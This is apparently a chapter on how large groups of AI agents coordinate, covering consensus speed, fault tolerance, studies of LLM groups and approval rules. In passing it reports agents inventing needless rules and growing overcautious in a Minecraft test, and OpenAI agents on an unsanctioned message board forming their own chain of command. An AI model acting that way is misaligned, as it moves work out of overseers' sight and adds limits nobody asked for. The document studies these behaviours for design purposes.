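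How long agreement takes depends on which agents exchange values with each other. The network's Laplacian matrix records these links, with a row and a column for each agent. The diagonal holds each agent's number of neighbours, a −1 marks each link, and all other entries are 0. Any disagreement is a sum of patterns, each of which fades at its own rate without changing shape. The eigenvalues of the matrix are these rates. The smallest is always 0 and corresponds to complete agreement, which doesn't change. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the rate of the slowest-fading disagreement, so *An Overview of Recent Progress in the Study of Distributed Multi-agent Coordination* (2012) gives it as the worst-case speed of agreement.

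In a ring, the longest-lasting disagreement varies gradually from high values on one side to low values on the other. Neighbours differ only slightly, so each round changes their values very little. For a ring of n agents, λ₂ is 2 − 2cos(2π/n), or about 39/n² when n is large. For a fully connected group, λ₂ is n, and a step of 1/n brings every agent to the average in one round. The table uses a step of ¼ for the ring.

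| Agents | λ₂ in a ring | Rounds to halve the slowest disagreement in a ring | λ₂ when fully connected | Links when fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 7 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.0039 | 700 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000004 | 7 million | 10,000 | 49,995,000 |

The ring is too slow at this size, and the fully connected group needs each agent to read 9,999 values in every round. A good compromise is for each agent to exchange values with ten others chosen at random, which requires only 50,000 links for 10,000 agents. λ₂ is then about 4 however large the population is, and with a step of 0.1 the disagreement shrinks by about 40% a round.

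A higher λ₂ also goes with greater resilience to failures, according to *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), although very dense networks tolerate less message delay. If two agents on opposite sides of a ring fail, the ring splits in two, λ₂ drops to 0, and each piece settles on its own average.

Agents often have to agree on things that can't be averaged, such as the name of a function. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, studied how language models settle such questions. They formed groups of 24 agents from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. The labels were meaningless five-letter strings, so none was better than another. Each agent could remember twenty labels and began with twenty copies of its own model's label. At each step, a random speaker gave a label, and a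 random listener added it to its memory and dropped the oldest one. In all seven families tested, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. In groups that mixed only two Claude models, the larger model's label won 81% of the time. When three models of similar size from different families were mixed, none clearly dominated.

Agents with equal authority can thus have very unequal influence. Minegishi and colleagues say this happens because stronger models tend to amplify whatever is most common in their memory, and so speak more consistently. If the company mixes a few strong agents with many cheap ones, they may all agree only because the cheap agents have adopted the strong agents' view.

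A group's size can affect what it decides as well as how long it takes. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations built from the same model and doing the same task. Some reached opposite outcomes only because they differed in size, and a group could settle on the reverse of what each agent would choose alone, as Quadir explains in a summary for City St George's, University of London. A company that tests a networked design with 20 agents therefore can't assume that 10,000 will decide the same way.

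### Agreement when some members are faulty or hostile

A single stubborn agent can ruin averaging. If it keeps repeating 1,000 and ignores its neighbours, every other agent in a connected network gradually moves to 1,000. A hostile agent can do more damage by telling different agents different things. Around 1980, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed that, without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them behave this way.

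A group of three agents is too small to cope with one bad member. Suppose agent A tells B and C whether to release an update. B hears "release" from A, but C claims that A told it "hold". B can't tell whether A gave them different instructions or C is lying.

If a fourth agent, D, joins, then B, C and D tell one another what they heard from A, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If A is honest and C lies, B and D each still have two true reports. If A is the liar, the other three are honest, so they all compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. The three-agent argument also applies to larger groups, because three blocs of f agents each are in the same position as A, B and C alone.

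With digital signatures, B could show that A had signed two contradictory orders, and C could not forge an order from A. If messages also arrive within a known time, the honest members can agree no matter how many bad ones there are. Signing a message takes a software agent little computation, so the company should have its agents sign their messages.

Because 10,000 is 3 × 3,333 + 1, the company's population could in theory tolerate 3,333 bad agents even without signatures. But if every member writes to every other, one round among 10,000 agents takes about 100 million messages. A committee of 13 needs only 156 messages a round and tolerates four bad members, so a small committee is more practical for decisions such as approving a release.

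The bound also assumes that the number of bad members stays within f. A flaw in the shared weights could make all 13 committee members wrong at the same time, and an agent that can copy itself could add bad members at will. Agreement also doesn't make a decision correct. In the example where A lies, the three honest agents agree on an instruction that may be worthless.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

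The largest published success for a networked group came in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that it can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid at rest can develop unlimited speeds within a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and each could message any other. They finished 88 hours after the first agents launched and sent 2.7 million messages. Producing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

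A group of 10,000 agents has nearly 50 million possible pairs. Any agent could write to any other, but if each message had a single recipient, at least 94% of those pairs never exchanged one. Each agent sent an average of 270 messages, or about three an hour. The agents produced some 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, most of which was presumably reasoning.

The agents coordinated as peers within each group, but OpenAI's staff directed the groups. The staff gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. After nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The successful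 group had received such help.

Noam Brown, a multi-agent reasoning researcher at OpenAI, thinks earlier attempts to make agents cooperate relied on too much guidance and would not have scaled. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents they can message, and that the agents create their own structures to suit the task. If Brown is right, designers should spend less effort on designing organisations for agents and more on training agents to organise themselves.

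The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. Brown said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," and gave most of it to the strength of the underlying model. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) uses the public price of GPT-6 Astra to estimate the cost of the whole project. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million.

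Understanding AI also reports an estimate by Toby Ord of Oxford University that the speed of a swarm of GPT-5.6 Sol agents increases roughly as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. On that basis, 10,000 agents are about three to five times as fast as 1,000, so 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days to find the proof that 10,000 found in 88 hours. The model that found the proof may well have scaled differently.

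### When groups split into camps

An agent can check a step in a peer's proof without trusting the peer, but groups find it harder to settle a question when each member has different evidence and can't inspect anyone else's. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) tested this at NTT Research and Harvard in *Flag Game*. Each agent saw a rectangle covering a sixteenth of a hidden national flag, and the group had to identify the country from 28 options. At each step, one random agent told another its guess and a one-sentence reason, and each agent remembered the last eight messages it had heard. With GPT-4o agents, the average share who had the right answer was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger groups.

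The table shows how about 40 runs at each size ended. The ranges reflect different definitions of agreement and of a camp. The remaining runs ended with scattered answers.

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

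Pavlova and Tanaka explain the pattern with a simple model. A few agents see a piece of evidence that points clearly to the true country, some see one that points clearly to a rival, and the rest copy what they hear. With their illustrative probabilities, a group of four has a 25% chance that no member holds decisive evidence for the truth, so it can easily agree on a mistake. In a group of 16, that chance is only 0.4%, but the chance that somebody holds misleading evidence rises from about 50% to 94%. Agents convinced by either kind of evidence don't give way, so the undecided agents keep hearing both answers, and the split becomes more stable as the group grows. The model explains the camps better than the peak in accuracy, which it produces only when the mix of evidence varies between runs, as it did in the experiment.

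Large groups were also harder to correct. When the researchers gave one in eight agents a piece that clearly identified the flag, accuracy improved by 40% in groups of eight but by only about 17% in groups of 128. They consider a split less dangerous than a shared mistake, because some members of a divided group still have the right answer. That seems right for a company that watches for disagreement. An engineer can investigate if the deploying agents disagree about whether an update is safe, but would have no reason to do so if 500 agents wrongly agreed.

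NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) presents the result as evidence that teams of agents have an optimal size. Such a size may exist, but it is unlikely to be 16 for other work, because the result comes from one old model, one puzzle and one way of exchanging messages. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When eight agents could all see one another's guesses, instructions to take those guesses more seriously raised accuracy from 54% to 81%.

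### Procedure and unplanned leaders

The Minecraft test with the 11-minute debate about fertiliser shows that a group of peers can also organise itself too much. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that the researchers put 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol into the game for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. The agents could message one another and keep shared files. Within 90 seconds they had felled nearly every tree in reach, but 22 characters died before the twentieth minute. The group then became very cautious, although characters that died lost little more than their equipment.

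The agents made more and more rules from then on. One agent threw a roast chicken to a hungry colleague, but a third agent picked it up and ate it. The group held a review and decided that food must go into labelled chests. Seven messages mentioned throwing before the incident and 125 did afterwards, including 85 warnings. Another agent asked eleven colleagues for string to make a fishing rod, then killed a spider and got the string itself, but by then its character was too hungry to walk to the water. The agents sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 an hour each, compared with about three an hour each in the Navier–Stokes run.

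Nobody had appointed a leader, but 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to Ada, the first name in the directory. Ada received 616 direct messages and wrote a plan for the settlement, and Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that other agents began asking it for permission before they acted. The order of the directory had turned a group of peers into something close to a hierarchy. The agents were copies of one model reading the same list, so it isn't surprising that nearly all of them made the same choice. Showing each agent the names in a different order would probably have prevented this.

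This was one run with one model, so it can't show how often groups of agents end up like this, but according to Tom's Hardware, the researchers said the behaviour resembled what they had seen when working with coding agents. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes a smaller group with a more definite goal that did far better. Four Gemini agents had to kill the game's final boss, and nobody assigned them roles. Within about ten minutes, one had proposed a division of labour in the chat, and the group succeeded despite 605 deaths. The tests differed in model, group size and task, so any of these could explain the better result.

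Outside games, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the unsanctioned message board of July 2026 formed a network with its own hierarchy. They were meant to work separately, but one agent assigned work and others delegated it further. A company that wants its agents to remain peers has to keep monitoring which agents ask others for permission. Counting messages would be an easy first step. If each message in the Minecraft test had one recipient, the average agent received 118, and Ada's 616 would have stood out long before the three-hour test ended.

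## Tests of the designs on the same work

OpenAI's 10,000 agents, the Minecraft settlement and Cursor's planners differed in model, task and budget as well as organisation, so we can't tell from comparing them which design works better. A fair test gives each design the same model, task and amount of computing. Several research groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly with ten agents or fewer. They measured how much of the work the agents got right, not whether teams behave as safely as single agents.

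### Five designs on one budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison and extended it in 2026. They set a single agent against four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work on the same task without any contact. A final step strings their answers together without comparing them.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator that divides the task, checks the reports and combines them. The other agents communicate only with the orchestrator, so this is a small hierarchy.
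- A decentralised team is a network in which every agent exchanges messages with every other, in rounds of debate, until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets its members send one another some messages, which makes it one kind of mixed design.

The researchers tested all five designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. They used eight models on two further benchmarks because Anthropic had withdrawn the ninth. This made 260 configurations (4 × 45 + 2 × 40). They kept the prompts, tools and total amount of computing the same, so each member of a team got fewer steps than the single agent.

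The table shows the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks and how that rate changed when a team did the work.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
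| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The percentage changes are relative. Centralised teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent agents lowered the success rate in Minecraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. Hybrid teams did nearly as well as centralised and decentralised ones in financial analysis (+73.1%) and had the smallest loss in Minecraft (−39.1%). On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents gained 1.7% and centralised teams lost 19.2%. The average change over all teams and tasks is −0.3%, but this is little help in choosing a design for a particular job.

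The transcripts suggest why the results differ so much. In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news about a merger, then the company's filings, and examined neither in depth. In a centralised team, three separate agents studied regulation, filings and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a stone wall, move six blocks into place and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the crafting and two more to unnecessary jobs, one researching the recipe and the other checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

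The company with 10,000 agents has both kinds of work. Finding out why invoices are wrong may involve the tax rules, the history of the code and the customers' complaints, and three agents can look into these separately. Moving the invoicing database to a new version is a series of steps, each depending on the result of the last, so agents working on it as a team would mostly hinder one another.

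When a job divides well, a team's advantage over a single agent grows as the job gets bigger. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) tested this by having agents plan routes on maps. On the smaller maps, a team met the required standard in 39 of 40 runs and a single agent in 32. When the task covered two floors, each agent in the team dealt with only one floor. The team met the standard on both floors in 19 runs, and the single agent in 9. Taking the best of six separate attempts raised the single agent's successes to only 16.

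### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues measured overhead as the extra turns a team needs, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. The hybrid team's overhead was 515%, so it took more than six times as many turns as a single agent. All the designs had the same budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so a design that took more turns had fewer tokens for each one. The third column below is the budget divided by the number of turns, and the last is each design's average failure rate divided by the single agent's.

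| Design | Turns (overhead) | Tokens per turn | Errors, trace measure | Errors, task measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 670 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 11.4 (58%) | 420 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 (263%) | 180 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 27.7 (285%) | 170 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 (515%) | 110 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Doubling the size of a team also more than triples the number of turns, according to a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted. In it, turns rise roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.724. They conclude that with a fixed token budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for reasoning. A company can raise the budget, however. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem each produced around 13 million tokens, about 2,700 times what an entire team had for one attempt in this test.

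### Why one measure of error gives 17.2 and another 1.2

The last two columns of the table seem to contradict each other. Independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 on one measure, but on the other they fail only 1.18 times as often as a single agent.

The trace measure uses everything the agents wrote while they worked to estimate how much extra work arose because mistakes spread or coordination failed. The task measure is the share of tasks the team failed divided by the share the single agent failed. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than the average success rates they report imply.

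Suppose an agent in the company reads the wrong starting date for the new sales tax and passes it to three colleagues, who write code, tests and customer notices based on it. The trace measure counts all of their wasted work. The task measure counts one failed task, or none if a final test catches the wrong date and the agents redo the work in time.

The task measure also cannot reach 17. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so a team that failed every one would score only 1.87. The trace figures are better read as a rough guide to how much cleaning up each design needs, and even then with caution, because the researchers calculated one figure for each design and applied it to every benchmark. When they accounted for the other measures of coordination, the trace measure had no significant effect on success.

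Checking by an orchestrator or by peers reduced some kinds of mistake. Single agents omitted facts they had already established at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, depending on the task, compared with 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. Misread messages and conflicting assignments were more common in hybrid teams, at a rate of 12.4%, than in decentralised teams (3.2%) or centralised ones (1.8%). Agents in a hybrid team can get instructions from both the orchestrator and their peers, and these can conflict, so the designer has to decide in advance which take precedence.

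### How far these results reach

Kim and colleagues used their data to build a statistical model that predicts success from the strength of the AI model, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. It accounts for about 37% of the variation among configurations that were not used to build it (R² = 0.373). A simpler version without the coordination measures reaches 0.360, so those measures add little. The full version is better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and predictions of success rates were much less accurate for a benchmark left out of the data, so a company with a new kind of work would still have to run its own trial.

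They also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents do more harm than good once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, and it agreed with 94% of the results on the two further benchmarks. The rule seems plausible, since a strong agent leaves less for a team to improve.

The office tasks don't fit the rule, though: a single agent succeeded on 62.9% of them and a decentralised team still did better. The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than it looks. The rule depends on the coefficient that links the single agent's score to the number of agents, which fails both of the researchers' robustness checks. The coefficient for the single agent's score alone passes both, but it shows little more than that teams also do better on easier tasks.

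The main comparison used teams of no more than four agents, with a side test of up to nine, and its strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a newer system that gives each agent a defined responsibility and conditions its work must meet, with reviews in a shared workspace. On long command-line tasks, it raised the pass rate of three 2026 models by 10 to 15 percentage points over baseline agents, whereas centralised teams had lost 19.2% on the shorter command-line tasks that Kim and colleagues used. The models, tasks and systems all differ, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results.

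### Cursor's three attempts

Benchmark tasks are short, and a design that handles them may fail over a week. Cursor's experiments ran long enough to show this, but were less strictly controlled.

In the first attempt, all agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its entry, and a lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task. Lin reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Agents held the lock too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking it. Much of this was bad engineering, and brief locks that expired automatically would probably have avoided most of the waiting.

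Cursor next tried optimistic writes. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem from beginning to end, and work went on for long periods without progress.

The second failure is stronger evidence against flat designs, at least with the models of the time. OpenAI's agents later solved the Navier–Stokes problem working as peers, but OpenAI now trains some of its models for teamwork, and its staff directed the groups of agents.

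The third attempt introduced planners, workers and a judge. This arrangement built the web browser, producing more than a million lines of code in about a week. In another run, which took over three weeks, the agents replaced the framework behind Cursor's interface, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. Lin concluded that a moderate amount of structure is best, because agents with too little duplicate work and drift, while too much makes the system fragile.

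### The SQLite rebuild

Later in 2026 Cursor ran a closer comparison, which Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The old system and a new one each had to write the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or internet access. Cursor then scored the results with a test suite of millions of queries that the agents didn't know about. Both systems used the same four combinations of models, and each had four hours.

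After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests and the old one between 11% and 77%. The new system later passed all of them with every combination. The two systems differed more in how their agents worked than in their scores.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
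| Lines of code, Fable 5 planning | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code, Opus 4.8 planning | 19,013 | 4,645 |

A merge conflict arises when two agents change the same piece of code in incompatible ways. In the old system, 1,173 agents had edited the worst-affected file. The old system also saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, so judging the agents by their activity would have favored the worse system.

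The new system is a mixed design because different parts handle different control tasks. It assigns work through a tree, in which planners divide the goal and pass parts down to workers. The planners must make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches decide the same question.

Planners record these decisions in design documents that all agents can read. Any code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document, and the compiler checks the reference. If two planners unknowingly contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents and uses the references to find which code has to change. In the company, a design document could specify whether to round the tax on each line of an invoice or only on the total. The invoicing code and the refund code would both refer to it, so neither team could adopt its own rule unnoticed.

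A neutral agent settles merge conflicts. When workers settled conflicts themselves, they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. Cursor had earlier dropped its integrator, which merged everyone's work and became a bottleneck. The neutral agent handles only conflicts, so most changes don't have to wait for it.

Several reviewers check the work. Some see the worker's full transcript, some only its output and some only the codebase. Cursor also tried reviewers that run on different models. No single kind of reviewer catches everything, but different kinds tend to miss different faults. Lin suspects that this did much to keep the quality up.

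Cursor's agents had learned not to touch core code even when it needed to change, so the new system also lets any agent make a focused change outside its own area if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and adapt. This works in a program that no customer uses yet, but the company would be unlikely to want it for code that handles live payments.

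Stopping stayed with people. Cursor's staff paused the old Grok 4.5 run when its conflicts kept accelerating.

Cursor sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and it chose the task, the models and when to publish. The hidden test suite makes the scores fairly convincing. The explanation for them is less certain, because Cursor changed many parts without testing each one separately. Cursor had also wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but left it out after it went into runaway spirals unlike any seen with the other models, and there was no time to adjust its instructions. A design that works well with four combinations of models may therefore need rework for a new one.

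### Does a manager help?

The SQLite runs suggest that a strong planner is worth paying for. A run cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles, and $1,339 for similar quality with Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's inexpensive Composer 2.5 as worker. Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite in web research, where strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. The difference may come from the tasks. Dividing a database program into parts takes judgement, and explicit instructions leave the worker less to figure out, whereas a web search is easy to divide and most of the difficulty is in the searching.

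Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that adding a manager can make a team of agents perform worse. Their agents spent 12 hours improving a solution that software could score, such as a program meant to run fast on a graphics chip. In the flat teams of ten, agents had no assigned roles and posted what they had tried on a shared forum. In the managed teams, one agent assigned the work and collected the reports, and the workers never heard from one another. On all three tasks with usable results, the managed teams did worse than both the flat teams and agents working alone. On one of them, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5.

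Wang and colleagues blame the bottleneck, since workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it. But they took away the forum when they added the manager, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes. A manager who assigned work might have done well if the agents had kept their forum. That arrangement would be closer to Cursor's new system, in which planners assign the work but every agent can read the shared documents.

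### Settings between central and networked control

Most tests compare a few distinct designs. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, instead varied the share of decentralised work in small steps, using fifteen values of a number d between 0 and 1. They used one model and the same five agents throughout.

At d = 0, a manager receives the whole question, picks workers and reviews their results. At d = 1, the question goes to a network of agents, each of which can answer it, split it or forward it to another. At values in between, a coordinator divides the question into parts and sends each part at random to the manager or the network. Up to d = 0.5, the parts are small, and the chance that a part goes to the network is 2d. Above 0.5, the parts are larger, and the chance is 2d − 1. For example, about 40% of the parts go to the network at both d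 = 0.2 and d = 0.7, but the parts are larger at 0.7.

The table shows the share of correct answers on five collections of reasoning problems.

| Problems | Manager only | Best setting in between | Network only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied puzzles) | 21.7% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 66.7% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 66.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
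| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% | 4.2% |

No single setting was best on all five collections. A setting between the two ends did best on four of them, and also when the researchers repeated MMLU-Pro with agents that had practised on similar questions. This is weaker evidence for mixed designs than it seems, because there were thirteen settings in between and only one at each end, so one of the thirteen was more likely to come first by luck. Each setting also had only two or three runs.

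Dividing the question into parts probably mattered more than sharing authority between the manager and the network. At d = 0.0001, practically every part still went to the manager, yet accuracy on the puzzles rose from 21.7% to 75.0%. The best setting for the exam questions sent every part to the network, and the best for SMFR sent almost every part to the manager. Peng and colleagues say they can't attribute the gains to mixing the two.

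Accuracy also varied more from run to run when the parts were larger, with 1.1 to 4 times the variance of smaller parts. This is a reason for the company to hand out small tasks when it needs consistent results, even if larger ones sometimes turn out better.

### What more agents add

None of these comparisons shows whether the company should put ten agents or a thousand on one job. Anthropic tested different numbers of agents for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came between one agent and ten, and adding more helped much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30. The smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly made the work faster.

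Toby Ord similarly estimates that the speed of a GPT-5.6 Sol swarm grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5 to 0.7, so 10,000 agents would work only about 100 to 630 times as fast as one. Economists have made comparable estimates for teams of people.

The loss applies to agents that share a job. If the company instead forms 1,000 teams of ten and gives each a separate repair, each team counts as 3.2 to 5 agents, and all the teams together count as about 3,200 to 5,000. This would yield 8 to 32 times as much useful work as having all 10,000 agents share one job, provided that there are 1,000 repairs that don't affect one another. The estimate comes from one family of models and may not hold for 10,000 agents.

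Small teams can be the better choice even on a single job. Wang and colleagues compared one flat team of 100 with ten flat teams of ten, keeping only the best small team's result. The small teams won by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they made this comparison. A simple model explains why. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is μ + σ × a, where a grows slowly with N, from 0 for one attempt to about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

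On one machine-learning task, agents working alone averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The teams' measured advantage was 17%, somewhat more than these estimates imply. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt. A higher average could make up for that, but on all four tasks the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Agents quickly copied the best solution so far, which helps a small team but can leave a large one with too few different ideas.

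Each of the larger teams was run only one to five times. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and the unread posts, which may explain some of the decline. The method also needs a reliable way to score every attempt, so the company could use it to speed up a slow function but not to choose the clearest wording for an invoice.

The evidence conflicts on whether teams can do things that a single agent can't, however long it works. Noam Brown's view that the model deserves most of the credit for Navier–Stokes suggests that teams mainly save time. But Understanding AI reports that in a September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, teams scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and only the team completed one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

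Wang and colleagues' data support the Microsoft and Berkeley result. On the same machine-learning task, doubling an agent's time from 6 hours to 12 raised its average only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared a forum for 6 hours, at the same total cost, raised it by 5.4 points. A lone agent can get stuck on one approach, and more time doesn't help it change course. On a task of turning a difficult mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

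These findings are compatible with the results for Opus 5.5, where teams of 10 and 30 eventually matched a team of 100. A few agents may be enough to make a hard task possible, with further agents mostly making it faster. How many are enough will vary with the model and the task. When Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with a stronger model, teams added little on tasks that were easy for it but still helped a great deal on the hard ones.

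### Which work suits which design

The company can look at how the parts of a job depend on one another before it decides who should manage the agents.

| Feature of the work | Example in the company | Design to try first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step depends on the last | Moving a database to a new version | One agent | Kim and colleagues: every team lost 39% to 70% in Minecraft |
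| A few separate parts that someone must combine | Finding why invoices are wrong | A small hierarchy | Kim and colleagues: +80.8% in financial analysis |
| A wide search with no obvious place to start | Looking for the source of a rare fault | A small network | Kim and colleagues: +9.2% in web research |
| One goal, many possible approaches, automatic scoring | Speeding up a slow function | Several small networks in parallel | Wang and colleagues: 8% to 30% better than one large team |
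| Many different parts that must fit together | Rewriting the invoicing system | A mixed design with planners and a shared record | Lin: under 1,000 conflicts instead of over 70,000 |

The evidence is best for the first two rows, where the differences were large and the researchers held the budget constant. The gain in web research is small enough that using another model could reverse it. The only source for the last row is a company that sells such a system, but no other test in the table involved a product of comparable size.

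A single agent also takes the fewest resources to test, and the result helps in choosing a design. If the agent already does the job well, a team can add little. If it runs out of time or room in its context window, dividing the work among several agents may help. If it keeps returning to the same bad approach, adding peers that try different approaches may help more.

A single job can also need different forms of control at different stages. To adapt the software to a new sales tax, one agent might first work out what the law requires, since every later step depends on the answer. Planners could then divide the changes among many workers, and a single deploying agent could release the changes in a fixed order. The company would have to decide who takes over at each stage and make sure that agents from the previous stage stop acting on their old instructions.

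## Approval and responsibility: who answers for the whole

Whichever design the company chooses, its agents will ask to do things that could cause harm, such as putting new tax code on the live system. The company can let one reviewer decide or require several approvals. Reviewers sometimes reject good actions or approve bad ones, and a rule that reduces one mistake usually increases the other. Approvals also do little to prevent harm from the combined effect of many actions that each look fine on their own.

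### One approval or two

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (working paper 1985, final version 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging people who screen projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it. In a polyarchy, one acceptance is enough, because a project that one reviewer rejects can still go to another. These names describe only the approval rule, so a company whose agents each answer to one superior could use either rule.

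Suppose each of two reviewers approves 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 81% of good actions go ahead (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of bad ones do (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, only two rejections block an action, so 99% of good actions go ahead (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) and 36% of bad ones do (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests, of which 900 are good. The reviewers work in turn and stop as soon as the outcome is certain.

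| Rule | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 810 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Both of two must approve | 729 | 4 | 1,830 |
| One of two is enough | 891 | 36 | 1,170 |
| Two of three must approve | 875 | 10 | 2,194 |

The two rules for a pair of reviewers give different results only when the reviewers disagree. So, as Sah and Stiglitz point out, the choice depends on whether the disputed projects are worth accepting on average. Here the reviewers disagree about 162 good requests and 32 bad ones. Accepting them all is better unless a bad action does more than about five times as much harm as a good one does good.

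One approval therefore suits actions that the company can easily reverse, such as a change in a private working area, where a mistake takes a few minutes to fix. Two approvals suit irreversible actions, such as deleting customers' records or paying money to an outside account, where a mistake can do harm worth hundreds of times the action's value. The threshold for a second approval also depends on how common bad requests are, and it rises from five to about 56 if 99% of requests are good. An action counts as reversible only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake in time. For example, the company can restore old invoicing code in a minute, but it can't recall invoices that customers have already paid.

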